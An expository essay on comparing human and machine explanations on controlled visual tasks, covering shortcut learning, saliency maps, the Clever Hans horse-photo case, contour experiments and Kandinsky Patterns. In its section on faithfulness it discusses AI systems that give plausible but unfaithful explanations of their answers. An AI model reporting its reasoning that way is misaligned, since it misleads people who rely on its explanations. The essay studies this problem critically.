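# Comparing Human and AI Explanations on the Same Controlled Visual Tasks

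## What is compared when an AI's explanation is set beside a person's?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of AI research that tries to find out why a system gave a particular answer and to explain the reason in a way people can understand. In one branch of the field, researchers give a person and an algorithm the same images, have both sort them or answer questions about them, and compare their explanations. The comparison is clearest on a controlled visual task, where the designers generate or select the images by a known rule and can therefore vary every relevant property deliberately. The rule that decides which images belong to a category is called the ground-truth rule.

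In a very small task of this kind, each image shows one coloured shape, and the ground-truth rule puts circles in category A and squares in category B. In these images, every circle happens to be red and every square blue. An image classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to give each image one label from a fixed list. If a person sorts the images by shape and a classifier sorts them by colour, both get every image right.

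A test score does not separate the answer from the process that produced it or the explanation given for it. The answer is the label, and here the person and the classifier agree on it. The process is whatever happened between image and label. The person inspected an outline, while the classifier responded to colour. The explanation is the reason given by the person or system, or by somebody on the system's behalf, and it may not match the process. A blue circle would reveal the difference, since the person would put it in A and the classifier would put it in B, but the set contains no blue circle. The classifier has not exactly made a mistake, because "red means A" fits every example as well as "round means A" does. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a rule that fits the examples but is not the intended one.

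Real networks behave this way. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, describe a simple network trained to read handwritten digits from images in which each digit had its own colour. It reached 100% accuracy on those images and 23% on test images in which the colours no longer matched the digits. They also built a harder dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, from rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. One category required a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training images the large cube was always grey. A standard network scored 99.55% on held-out images that kept such coincidences and 70.34% on images without them.

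People tend to go by shape, but machines don't consistently go by colour. What a network goes by depends heavily on its training data, so researchers have to test it each time. According to *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a preference for shape over colour, texture or size is among the earliest biases children show in learning words. In experiments described in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), people who saw the shape of one object filled with the texture of another answered almost exclusively by shape, whereas networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their architecture. That result concerns texture rather than colour, and *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) cites earlier networks that preferred shape to colour.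 The experiments in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) did produce a colour bias, by training networks on categories defined by colour, and this took less data than producing a shape bias.

### What each form of explanation can express

A person can explain an answer by pointing, talking or writing down a rule. An image classifier outputs only a label, so getting an explanation from it requires a further procedure. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, will give a reason on request. But the same system produces both the reason and the answer, so the reason needs checking as much as the answer does.

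Most explanations of classifiers take the form of a saliency map, a heat map that scores each part of an image by its estimated importance to the output. The map shows which parts mattered, but not which of their properties did. A classifier that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape could both produce a bright patch over a red circle. Stammer and colleagues met this problem when a network trained on their coloured digits labelled a zero as a nine. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for drawing saliency maps, highlighted the pixels of the zero. This was the right object, but only someone who knew that all the nines in training had that colour could tell what had gone wrong. Stammer and colleagues liken this kind of explanation to a child who points at something but cannot say why it is relevant.

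Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, list what highlighting leaves out. It cannot give the value of a feature, so a bright patch on an eye does not show whether the eye is wide open or the lid tightened. It generally cannot show that the absence of something mattered. If it marks a green block and a blue block, it does not show whether the presence of both was enough or whether the green one had to stand on the blue one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the reader has to work out which concepts the highlighted pixels represent. A reader who sorts objects by shape will probably assume that shape was what mattered. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, use one of their case studies to show how a human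 point of reference can affect the interpretation of results.

A sentence can express everything the map leaves out, including reasons such as "because it is red", "because there is no square" and "because the green block is on the blue one". But sentences can be ambiguous ("because of the circle on the left" leaves unclear whether the circle's position matters), and a system can produce them without any link to the process they describe.

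Logical rules are more precise. Rabold and colleagues trained a small network to recognise images in which a green square lies to the left of a blue one. To explain a single answer, they first used LIME, a method that blanks out patches of an image and records how the output changes, to pick the three most important patches. They recorded the colours and relative positions of these patches, swapped the patches in pairs, and noted which of the altered images the network still classified as positive. This gave three positive and four negative examples, from which a rule-learning program called Aleph produced the rule that the image contains a green square to the left of a blue square. The rule could only use the terms that Rabold and colleagues supplied, which were colour and six spatial relations. If the network had relied on anything else, Aleph could not have expressed it in a rule.

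A program goes further than a rule because it sets out operations in order, and a computer can run them on new images. For example, a program might find the objects, keep the red ones, count them, and answer yes if there are more than two. *Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) mentions CLEVR, the set of rendered scenes from which CLEVR-Hans3 descends, as an example. CLEVR's designers wrote every question both as a sentence and as a program, which lets them determine precisely which reasoning skills an answer requires. Like rules, programs have a fixed vocabulary, and a program can match every answer a network gives while reaching those answers by different steps, just as "round" gives the same answers as "red" on the images above.

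Human explanations are often richer than any of these. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis of liver disease from tissue slides. He gave about a dozen findings. Several were that something was normal or intact, which a heat map cannot show.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

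*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for evaluating two qualities of an explanation separately. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is defined in the paper as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Comparisons with people usually measure plausibility as agreement with what people would say or mark.

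Suppose the classifier comes with a text generator that learned to write explanations from human examples. For the red circle, it writes "A, because it is round". Anyone doing the task would agree, so the explanation is plausible, but it is not faithful because the classifier used color. "A, because it is red" is faithful, but it looks like a mistake to someone who thinks the categories are shapes. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation shows how the model reached it.

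The saliency map over the circle is harder to classify because its faithfulness depends on how it is read. It is faithful if a reader takes it to mean only that these pixels mattered, but not if the reader takes it to mean that the outline mattered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, which one can assess only against a definite claim. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes.

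*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as the fit between an explanation and the user's understanding of the model, so it depends on what the user knows. Somebody who had noticed that all the circles were red would find "because it is red" believable. Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is pressing for language models, since *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train them favours plausible accounts of their answers over faithful ones. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, using proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with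 Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating these tests as an open problem.

People's explanations may also misreport how they reached an answer. The person who says "because it is round" presumably reports the process correctly, but people may not do so in harder cases. Holzinger and colleagues note that experts sometimes cannot explain their own decisions because they draw on too many different sources of information. A human explanation is therefore a standard for plausibility, but not an exact record of human thought.

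### Performance and competence

The classifier's perfect score also leaves open what it can do. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the observed score on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who cheats and scores well without competence, and a competent student who panics and fails. If the test is meant to measure sorting by shape, the colour classifier resembles the student who cheats.

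Both machines and people can perform below their ability on a test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that many classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels while people answer more freely, and that human vision is sharp only at its centre while a digital image may be equally sharp throughout. Such differences can lead two solvers with similar abilities to give different answers. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract visual puzzles, describes its average scores as what a paid internet worker will typically achieve at the given rate of pay, which is some way below the limit of human ability.

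Millière and Rathkopf argue that a machine doesn't lack an ability just because its reasons differ from a person's. A network that adds numbers by a general method is competent at addition even if no human uses that method, but one that looks up memorised sums is not, because what counts is whether the method carries over to new cases. One might object that human thought is the only proper yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of such abilities. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human thought is a good place to start looking, but that resemblance to it should not be a condition of success. This seems right for the coloured shapes too. The colour classifier is criticised because it fails on blue circles, and that criticism would not apply to a classifier that told circles from squares by some measurement no person makes.

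### Holzinger's scheme

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, offer a notation for all this. A statement *s*, made by a person or a machine, is a function of three things:

*s* = *f*(*r*, *k*, *c*)

Here *r* stands for the representations of an unknown or unobserved fact, and *k* stands for prior knowledge, which is contained in the algorithm for a machine and includes much that is tacit for a person. The context *c* is the technical environment in which the machine runs or the physical surroundings in which the person decides. Ideally, the human statement *s*ₕ and the machine statement *s*ₘ would be identical and match the ground truth, and the human model *m*ₕ that produces *s*ₕ would equal the machine model *m*ₘ that produces *s*ₘ.

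Holzinger and colleagues do not specify *f*, so the formula predicts nothing by itself. It is more of a list of the ways two solvers can differ. In the coloured-shapes case they differ mainly in *k*, because the person has seen circles in many colours, while the classifier was trained only on images in which red and round always occurred together. The case also shows why the ideal has to include the models. *m*ₕ and *m*ₘ differ even though *s*ₕ and *s*ₘ both equal the ground truth for every image in the set.

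Holzinger and colleagues give two reasons why the ideal fails in practice. First, the ground truth is not always well defined, especially in medical diagnosis. Second, human models often rest on an understanding of causal mechanisms, while today's successful machine models typically rest on correlation or related notions of similarity and distance. A controlled task solves the first problem because its designers set the ground truth, but the model may still rely on correlation, as the colour classifier shows.

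Holzinger and colleagues therefore distinguish explainability from causability. Explainability, in their technical sense, highlights the parts of the machine's representations and model that contributed to its accuracy in training or to a particular prediction, without reference to a human model. Causability is the extent to which an explanation brings its user to a preset level of causal understanding in a given setting. It depends on whether the explanation works, how much effort it takes and how satisfied the user is with it. A method that traces the label "A" to the red values of certain pixels provides explainability even if nobody reads the result. Causability concerns whether a reader learns from the explanation that a change of colour would change the label. They propose measuring it with a ten-item questionnaire, the System Causability Scale.

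In the 2019 paper, Holzinger and colleagues call explainability a property of a system and causability a property of a person. This is a little loose, since their definition of causability rates an explanation for a given user and purpose, but the distinction shows the practical difficulty. A person's explanation already refers to a human model, *m*ₕ. For a machine's explanation, either the machine's model, *m*ₘ, has to be causal or somebody has to build a mapping between *m*ₘ and *m*ₕ. Müller and Holzinger compare building this mapping to finding the same areas on two completely different maps.

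### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers look for that mapping in image regions, stated rules, errors and usefulness to a reader. They compare regions by laying a saliency map over a human attention map, which records where people looked, clicked or marked. The two maps could agree almost perfectly on the red circle even though the person and the AI have different reasons for their answers. Comparing stated rules would distinguish "round" from "red", provided that the system follows the rule it states. A vision-language model might rely on colour but write "round".

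Researchers can compare errors without asking either solver for an explanation. They record which images each solver gets wrong and check whether both get the same ones wrong. Neither solver makes mistakes on the original set, so it gives researchers no errors to compare. If they add blue circles and red squares, the classifier gets exactly those wrong, while the person gets them right. This pattern is good evidence that the two use different processes, but researchers need well-chosen images to show what the difference is.

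Usefulness is whether explanations help a reader predict what the classifier will do with a blue circle, or tell when to distrust it. Usefulness matters a great deal in practice, but it is weak evidence about how the classifier reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text-reading system whose heat maps highlight random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and do better at their task, without knowing which words the system had relied on.

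## Why must people and algorithms explain the same controlled images?

Suppose a person explains how she sorted one set of shapes, and a rule-learning program explains how a classifier sorted another. Her circles came in many colours, so she mentions only shape. The classifier's circles were all red, and the program's rule includes colour. The images could account for the whole difference between the explanations, because she might have mentioned colour too if all her circles had been red. Researchers can rule this out by giving the person and the classifier the same images.

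The images must be controlled as well as shared, because in ordinary photographs many features tend to occur with the category, as riders and wooden hurdles do with horses. A solver could rely on any of these features and still label most images correctly, so researchers can learn little about its reasons from its answers. Sometimes nobody knows the correct reason, which Holzinger and colleagues regard as a particular problem in medical diagnosis. If a pathologist and a network mark different parts of a tissue slide, a researcher can record that they disagree but cannot score either explanation, and both parts might contain real signs of disease.

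On a controlled visual task, the designers can avoid both problems.

### How two extra images separate four rules

Imagine ten training images with one object in each. Five show a red circle and carry the label "yes", and five show a blue square and carry the label "no". Every red object is round, so "red" and "round" both fit all ten images. So do "red and round" and "red or round". More red circles and blue squares would not help, since all four rules would fit ten thousand of them just as well. The rules disagree only about objects that are missing from the set:

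| Object | "red" | "round" | "red and round" | "red or round" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (in training) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue square (in training) | no | no | no | no |
| Blue circle (added) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Red square (added) | yes | no | no | yes |

A solver that answers "yes" to the blue circle cannot be using "red", but it could be using either "round" or "red or round". Its answer to the red square shows which. Each of the four rules gives a different pair of answers to the two added images, so a solver's answers show which of the four it is using. A counterfactual figure is an image on which a proposed rule and the ground-truth rule disagree. If "round" is the ground-truth rule, both added images are counterfactual figures for "red".

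The number of rules that fit the training images grows very quickly with the number of properties. Two yes-or-no properties give four kinds of object. The training images fix the labels of two kinds, and the other two could each have either label, which leaves 2² = 4 rules. Suppose the circles are also all large and the squares all small. There are now eight kinds of object, six of them unseen, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the same ten images. A fourth property that also separates the circles from the squares raises the number to 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Most of these rules would seem absurd to a person, but a network may still learn one of them.

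Adding the new images to the training set, with their labels, pushes both solvers towards the intended rule. A comparison of explanations needs the images in the test instead, where they reveal which rule each solver has already learned. If a system gives "round" as its explanation but then rejects the blue circle, the explanation is wrong.

### The horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, documented a real case of the same problem. They examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very accurately. To see what each classifier relied on, they drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides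 a classifier's output score among the pixels of the image.

The heat map highlighted the horse and its rider for the network, but for the older Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, where about one-fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

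Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. The neural network showed such behaviour too. It recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image, which the researchers had added only because the network required square inputs. They missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it later with a program that groups similar heat maps. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* has since recreated the horse analysis with published tools.

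The heat map was useful here because the tag, unlike a horse's colour, occupied a separate area of the picture. But the strongest evidence came from the edited photographs. The images of the Ferrari with and without a tag are a controlled pair, made after the fact, that differ in a single property.

### What the images need

Designers who make such images from scratch need a known rule, because otherwise nobody can score an explanation as right or wrong. People must also be able to recognise the objects easily, because someone who cannot make out a shape may give a poor explanation for reasons unrelated to how she sorts shapes. The properties have to vary independently, so that every combination can occur, including the blue circle. Designers also need to be able to generate images on demand, since they often cannot know which image they need until somebody has proposed an explanation. If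 a classifier's explanation mentions size, for example, they need small circles and large squares.

Holzinger, Kieseberg and Müller list much the same requirements for Kandinsky Patterns, a family of test images made of simple geometric shapes. The images should be mathematically controllable and understandable to human observers, and they should come with a ground truth and a generator that can produce both false patterns and counterfactuals. Holzinger, Saranti and Mueller (2021), in *KANDINSKYPatterns*, add that both people and algorithms should be able to describe the patterns.

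Researchers can score explanations against a known rule, but a solver doesn't have to use that rule. Holzinger, Saranti and Mueller note that some systems gave the expected answers to questions about CLEVR's rendered scenes without necessarily following the reasoning steps that its designers had defined. Varying features independently is also harder than it sounds, even for researchers who are looking out for shortcuts.

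### An experiment on closed contours

Funke and colleagues tested whether people and networks could distinguish closed contours, lines that join up to enclose an area, from open ones. Vision scientists believe people do this by contour integration, which combines information from distant parts of the image. Funke and colleagues expected networks to do poorly because networks seem to rely mostly on local detail.

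Each image contained a main contour of three to nine straight segments, surrounded by 10 to 25 distracting lines. The contour was closed in one category and had a gap in the other. The images came in pairs, one from each category, with identical distractors and almost identical main contours, so that only the gap differed. The network trained on one image from each pair, and the test used both.

People picked out the closed contour 88.39% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network already trained to classify photographs, reached 99.95% after further training on 14,000 of the drawings. These scores alone do not show that the network had learned what a closed contour is, or that it integrated contours as people do.

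Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 variants of the images without retraining it. Accuracy stayed high when they removed the distractors, gave the contour more edges or used curved lines, as long as the contour was not too large. It fell almost to chance when they changed the thickness or colour of the lines or used dashed curves. They had adjusted the network's decision threshold separately for each variant, so a badly placed threshold does not explain the failures. People scored 90.52% when the lines were white instead of black, which suggests that they were not using the same method as the network. Funke and colleagues expected people to cope with the other variants too, which seems likely, but they report human results only for white lines.

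They also trained BagNet-33, a version of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so cannot follow a line around the image. It still reached close to 90%. Its heat maps showed that it often recognised an open contour by a short line segment with a loose end. The lines in the distractors were all longer than a patch, so a short line with a loose end could only belong to an open main contour. The designers had left this shortcut in the images despite using matched pairs, and they found it only by training a second network.

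ResNet-50 apparently used something other than BagNet-33's clue. In one variant, some distractors also had short lines, which hid that clue. BagNet-33 failed on these images, but ResNet-50 did well. The experiment doesn't show what rule ResNet-50 used, but it does show that a solver can score well on this task without contour integration, so a high score is not evidence of contour integration.

### The same images under different conditions

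The network's higher score (99.95% against 88.39%) does not show that it is better at the task, because people and the network were tested and trained differently. Funke and colleagues report that people saw two images for 100 milliseconds each, with a short pause in between, and had 1.2 seconds to report which one contained the closed contour. The network judged one image at a time, with no equivalent of the 100-millisecond limit. It went through its 14,000 training images ten times, while people had a practice session of 48 trials for each line colour and feedback after every answer. But people already had a lifetime of experience looking at outlines, while the network had only its earlier training on photographs.

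Resolution also matters when comparing people with networks. Firestone discusses adversarial examples, which are images that researchers have changed slightly, using calculations, to make a network misclassify them. People often cannot see the changes, and Firestone points out that some are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Some commentators had taken people's failure to see them as evidence that people and networks process images in completely different ways. Firestone also describes work by Elsayed and colleagues, who put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that would still fool them. To make the networks call a cat a dog, they had to give the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the image briefly also tended to call it a dog.

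Based on this case, Firestone recommends limiting machines the way humans are limited, and he also recommends limiting humans the way machines are. Some networks have to pick a label from a fixed list, which makes it less strange that they confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels from that list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

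He also advises adapting the task to each solver where equal conditions would be misleading. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs step by step until people could no longer recognise the object. At that point, the share of people who recognised it dropped by 0.71, while the accuracy of computer vision systems on the same crops dropped by only 0.14. They concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with crops that a network could only just recognise, and the network's drop was 0.99. That figure comes from only three photographs, because the network could not reliably classify the other six they tried, but they also found a large drop on a bigger sample from ImageNet.

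Giving each solver its own images made the comparison fairer because the researchers had chosen the shared crops by human performance. Shared images can avoid this selection bias if a generator draws them from a rule, without selecting them by either solver's results, although its designers may still choose shapes and properties that happen to suit people.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, build on Firestone's advice with instructions for running a study. They advise researchers to design the task around the differences between human and machine cognition, match the trials, and follow the ordinary practices of experimental psychology, such as piloting the task, recruiting enough people and reporting how much they vary. These practices are less common than one might expect. For example, they mention a claim of superhuman image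 classification that relied on a single human annotator.

Their own study tested one-shot learning, or learning a category from one example. To keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, they used computer-generated nonsense objects and labelled the categories with letters. The 134 participants saw five examples from each of five categories and one example from a new category, and then sorted further objects. Blurred reminder images stayed on the screen because the study was not meant to test memory. On the easy trials, people scored 95.8% for the new category and 94.6% for the familiar ones, while a classifier built on a small ResNet scored 54.4% and 92.7%.

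Cowley and colleagues attribute the classifier's drop to poor handling of unequal numbers of examples, rather than an inability to learn from one example. The classifier labelled each object by finding the most similar stored examples, and it had one stored example of the new category but five of each of the others. On the hard trials with familiar categories, it outscored the participants, 79.6% to 71.9%. Cowley and colleagues also admit that participants might have solved the task by matching objects directly to the blurred reminders, despite being told not to.

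Instructions and input format can also affect the comparison. A person can misread a question, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra task demands can hide a model's abilities. A language model that receives a written list of shapes and positions does not have to find the shapes. Researchers can also be unfair to machines. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging them by an inflated picture of human competence.

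Funke and colleagues give a similar checklist of five points: isolate the property of interest, align the conditions, distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary, test whether the finding generalises, and resist human bias. A case on which they and Firestone disagreed shows why the checklist is useful. Kim and colleagues had trained nine networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same, and all of them performed at or near chance. Firestone argued that human limitations or restricted answers could not explain this, and took it as a sign of a deep difference. But the networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues trained the much deeper ResNet-50 on 28,000 images per problem and got above 90% on every problem in the same test. Firestone's conclusion therefore seems too strong, at least about what such networks can learn. ResNet-50 still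 did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones when it had only 1,000 training images. Funke and colleagues draw no conclusion from that, because nobody can test how quickly a person would learn these problems without years of prior visual experience.

### From simple shapes to photographs and tissue slides

One objection is that these comparisons matter little outside the laboratory, because a network could use one process for coloured circles on a plain background and another for a cluttered photograph or a tissue slide. Funke and colleagues give this some support, insisting that a mechanism that matters in one setting may not matter in another and that researchers have to test each extension explicitly.

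Holzinger and colleagues, who designed Kandinsky Patterns, reply that their images come from medical practice. They had observed that pathologists explain slides in terms of shapes, colours, similarity and geometric arrangement. This is a good reason to choose geometric patterns over other artificial tasks, but it does not show that the results apply to real slides. Pathologists must also recognise the structures on a slide, and the designers deliberately removed that difficulty by using easily recognisable objects.

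Controlled images mainly test methods of explanation. If a saliency method cannot distinguish "red" from "round" when researchers know the answer, they have grounds to doubt what it appears to show on a slide, where they don't know the answer. Success on simple shapes is weaker evidence because the test is easy. Researchers should also interpret failure with care, since a network trained on photographs might behave oddly on line drawings just because they are unfamiliar.

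Researchers can also apply some of this control to photographs. Firestone describes how Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in a whole set of training photographs with textures from other images, so that the cats had only their shape in common. Networks trained on these images came to classify by shape instead of texture. The remedy is the same as adding blue circles and red squares to the ten images. Funke and colleagues instead put photographs behind their contour drawings, hoping that a harder training task would make ResNet-50 more robust. Its performance changed on some of the variants, so even the background affected how well the results generalised.

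Holzinger and colleagues cite research in which people and models found different parts of a medical image helpful for a diagnosis, and in which people were sometimes more robust to changes in the image. But medical images are the hardest to make controlled versions of. A photograph of a horse still shows a horse after its source tag is removed, whereas changing one finding on a slide may change the diagnosis. Where the ground truth is uncertain, nobody can be sure whether the diagnosis has changed.

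## How do Kandinsky Patterns make an explanation checkable?

Kandinsky Patterns are sets of computer-generated images that contain simple coloured shapes and obey a known rule. Müller and Holzinger, of the Medical University Graz, introduced them in 2019, inspired by how pathologists explain slides. A pathologist has to put what she sees into a written diagnosis, and Holzinger (2019), in *From Interactive ML to Explainable AI*, points out that the medical report, not the image, is legally binding. Explaining a Kandinsky Pattern also means putting a visual category into words. Because the rule is known, researchers can test any proposed explanation by looking for an image on which it gives the wrong answer.

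Kandinsky Patterns are named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky, who taught at the Bauhaus art school and believed that yellow belongs with triangles, blue with circles and red with squares. Later studies of people's preferences usually gave inconsistent results, and Müller and Holzinger borrow only his simple visual elements. A strong association between blue and circles would interfere with the test, because people might see a rule in the images that the designers had not put there.

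### Figures, statements and patterns

Müller and Holzinger define a Kandinsky Figure as a single square image containing 1 to *n* geometric objects, each with a shape, a colour, a size and a position. The objects may not overlap or run over the edge, and a human observer must be able to recognise each one easily. The designer decides which values are allowed for these properties. In Müller and Holzinger's main example, every figure has exactly four objects, each of which is a circle, square or triangle and is red, blue or yellow.

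A statement is a true-or-false claim about a figure. It can be a sentence, such as "all the objects are red", or a function *s*(*k*) that takes a figure *k* and returns 1 or 0. If the function is an algorithm, it must be a pure function, meaning it always returns the same answer for the same figure.

A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all possible figures for which a given statement is true, and that statement is the pattern's ground truth. A pattern is therefore a collection of images, not an arrangement inside one image. Müller and Holzinger describe an "infallible authority" that decides which figures belong to the pattern. For coloured shapes, a short program can make this decision.

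Two statements are equivalent if they are true of exactly the same figures. When every figure has four objects, "more than half of the objects are red" is equivalent to "at least three objects are red". When every figure has six objects, the two statements are not equivalent, because three red objects are only half. Whether an explanation is correct therefore depends on which figures are possible as well as on its content.

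This definition is convenient for comparing people with machines, because researchers can apply a person's English rule and a program's formula to the same figures. But the definition concerns only the images, so a person's rule can count as correct even if she sorted the figures by vague resemblance.

Sentences are also harder to apply than functions. Müller and Holzinger remark that people always evaluate a sentence in a specific context, and they rank the concepts people use by complexity. The simplest are the properties of objects. Then come numbers and quantities ("more yellow objects than circles"), spatial relations ("red objects are on the left side"), and Gestalt concepts such as symmetry and proximity, which describe how people see separate things as a group. The most complex are domain concepts, such as a flower that somebody sees in a group of objects. A program can count red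 objects without dispute, but somebody has to decide what counts as a flower before a program can check for one.

Müller and Holzinger pose two problems. Problem 1 is to explain a pattern when the ground truth is unknown and only a limited number of figures have labels. Problem 2 is to produce an easily understandable sentence equivalent to the machine's explanation, by which they mean the classification algorithm itself.

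Problem 1 is the ordinary case, in which a person or program learns from examples. Problem 2 starts from a classifier that has already been trained. A trained network takes a figure and returns yes or no, so it fits the definition of a statement, and its pattern is the set of figures it accepts. Researchers can therefore check a sentence against either the ground truth or the network. If the network has learned the wrong rule, a correct solution to Problem 2 will misclassify exactly the same figures as the network.

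### Two wrong rules with the same score

In one of Müller and Holzinger's examples, the ground truth is that the figure contains two pairs of objects, with no object in both pairs. The objects in each pair have the same shape, and the colours match in one pair but differ in the other. A figure with two red circles, a blue triangle and a yellow triangle belongs to the pattern. A figure with two red circles and two blue squares does not, because the colours match in both pairs.

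They then consider two hypotheses that somebody might form after seeing a few figures:

- *h*₁: the figure has two pairs of objects with the same shape.
- *h*₂: the figure consists of two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour.

*h*₁ is too general because it leaves out the colours. *h*₂ is too specific because the ground truth allows squares, and also allows the triangles to be the matching pair. If *K*ₕ is the set of figures that a hypothesis accepts and *K*gt is the set that belongs to the pattern, then the hypothesis is wrong on the set

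(*K*ₕ \ *K*gt) ∪ (*K*gt \ *K*ₕ)

The backslash means "but not in". The left-hand part contains the figures that the hypothesis wrongly includes, and the right-hand part contains those it wrongly excludes. These are the hypothesis's counterfactual figures, and any one of them refutes it.

Müller and Holzinger don't say how large these sets are, but we can calculate their sizes from the definitions if we ignore the objects' size and position. Three shapes and three colours make nine kinds of object, so there are 495 ways to choose four objects, allowing repeats and ignoring order.

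*h*₁ accepts 153 of these combinations. If the pairs have different shapes, there are three ways to choose the shapes and six colour combinations for each pair, which gives 3 × 6 × 6 = 108. If all four objects have the same shape, there are three shapes and 15 colour combinations, which gives another 3 × 15 = 45.

The ground truth covers 81 combinations of shape and colour. If the four objects are two pairs of different shapes, there are three ways to choose the shapes, two ways to choose which pair matches in colour, three colours for that pair and three combinations of two different colours for the other, which gives 54. If all four objects have the same shape, nine of the 15 colour combinations qualify. For example, three red triangles and a blue one qualify because they can be split into a red pair and a pair with one of each colour. Two red triangles and two blue ones do not, because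 any split gives either two matching pairs or none. Nine combinations for each of the three shapes add the other 27.

*h*₂ accepts only nine combinations, three colour choices for the circles times three for the triangles, and all nine belong to the pattern.

| Rule | Combinations accepted | Accepted by mistake | Rejected by mistake | Correct out of 495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 81 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
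| *h*₁ | 153 | 72 | 0 | 85.5% |
| *h*₂ | 9 | 0 | 72 | 85.5% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 81 | 83.6% |

Each hypothesis is wrong on 72 combinations, but they have no mistakes in common. Two red circles with two blue squares refute *h*₁ but not *h*₂, while two red squares with a blue circle and a yellow circle refute *h*₂ but not *h*₁. Correcting the hypotheses means adding a condition to *h*₁ and removing some from *h*₂. Both score 85.5%, so the score doesn't distinguish between these errors, and it is barely better than the score for rejecting everything.

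The tie also depends on counting every combination once. If half of the test figures come from the pattern and half from outside it, *h*₁ is correct on 91.3% of them and *h*₂ on 55.6%. If a generator picks the shape and colour of each object at random, mixed combinations come up more often than uniform ones, and *h*₁ is correct on 86.7% of figures and *h*₂ on 89.0%. A rule's accuracy therefore changes with how the test figures are chosen, but the set of possible figures on which it fails stays the same.

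The count of 81 combinations assumes that four triangles can make two pairs. Müller and Holzinger's wording permits this, but a reader could easily take "two pairs" to mean two different shapes. Her rule would then accept only 54 combinations. If she tried it on 20 figures drawn at random from the 495 combinations, she would have about a one-in-three chance of classifying them all correctly and not noticing the problem. *h*₁ would pass the same test only about 4% of the time. A researcher who suspects the misunderstanding can check by generating one suitable figure with four triangles.

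Since size and position vary continuously in real Kandinsky Figures, nobody can list every possible figure, and random samples often miss a rule's rarer mistakes. The fewer mistakes a wrong rule makes, the more important it is to design figures that expose them.

### The three challenges

Müller and Holzinger published three sets of figures as challenges to other researchers. They stress that the main aim is to explain successful classification in statements people can understand, not to evaluate the classifiers.

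In the Objects and Shapes challenge, small objects form big squares, triangles and circles. A big shape never contains small objects of its own shape, so a big square contains no small squares. Big squares contain only blue and red objects, big triangles only yellow and red ones, and big circles only yellow and blue ones. A big square made of red and blue objects, some of them small squares, would meet the colour condition but break the shape condition, so a solver that had learned only the colour condition would wrongly accept it.

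The challenge is to find which algorithms can classify these figures, and to identify the layers and regions of a network that correspond to "small", "big" and the restrictions on shape and colour. In their 2021 restatement, Holzinger and colleagues ask for feature embeddings instead, meaning the lists of numbers that a network computes to represent an image. They explain that layers are parts of the architecture and don't correspond to concepts, and that the embeddings for different concepts may be entangled. This part of the challenge is much harder to check than a sentence, because the generator's rule determines which figures are correct but not where a network should represent "big".

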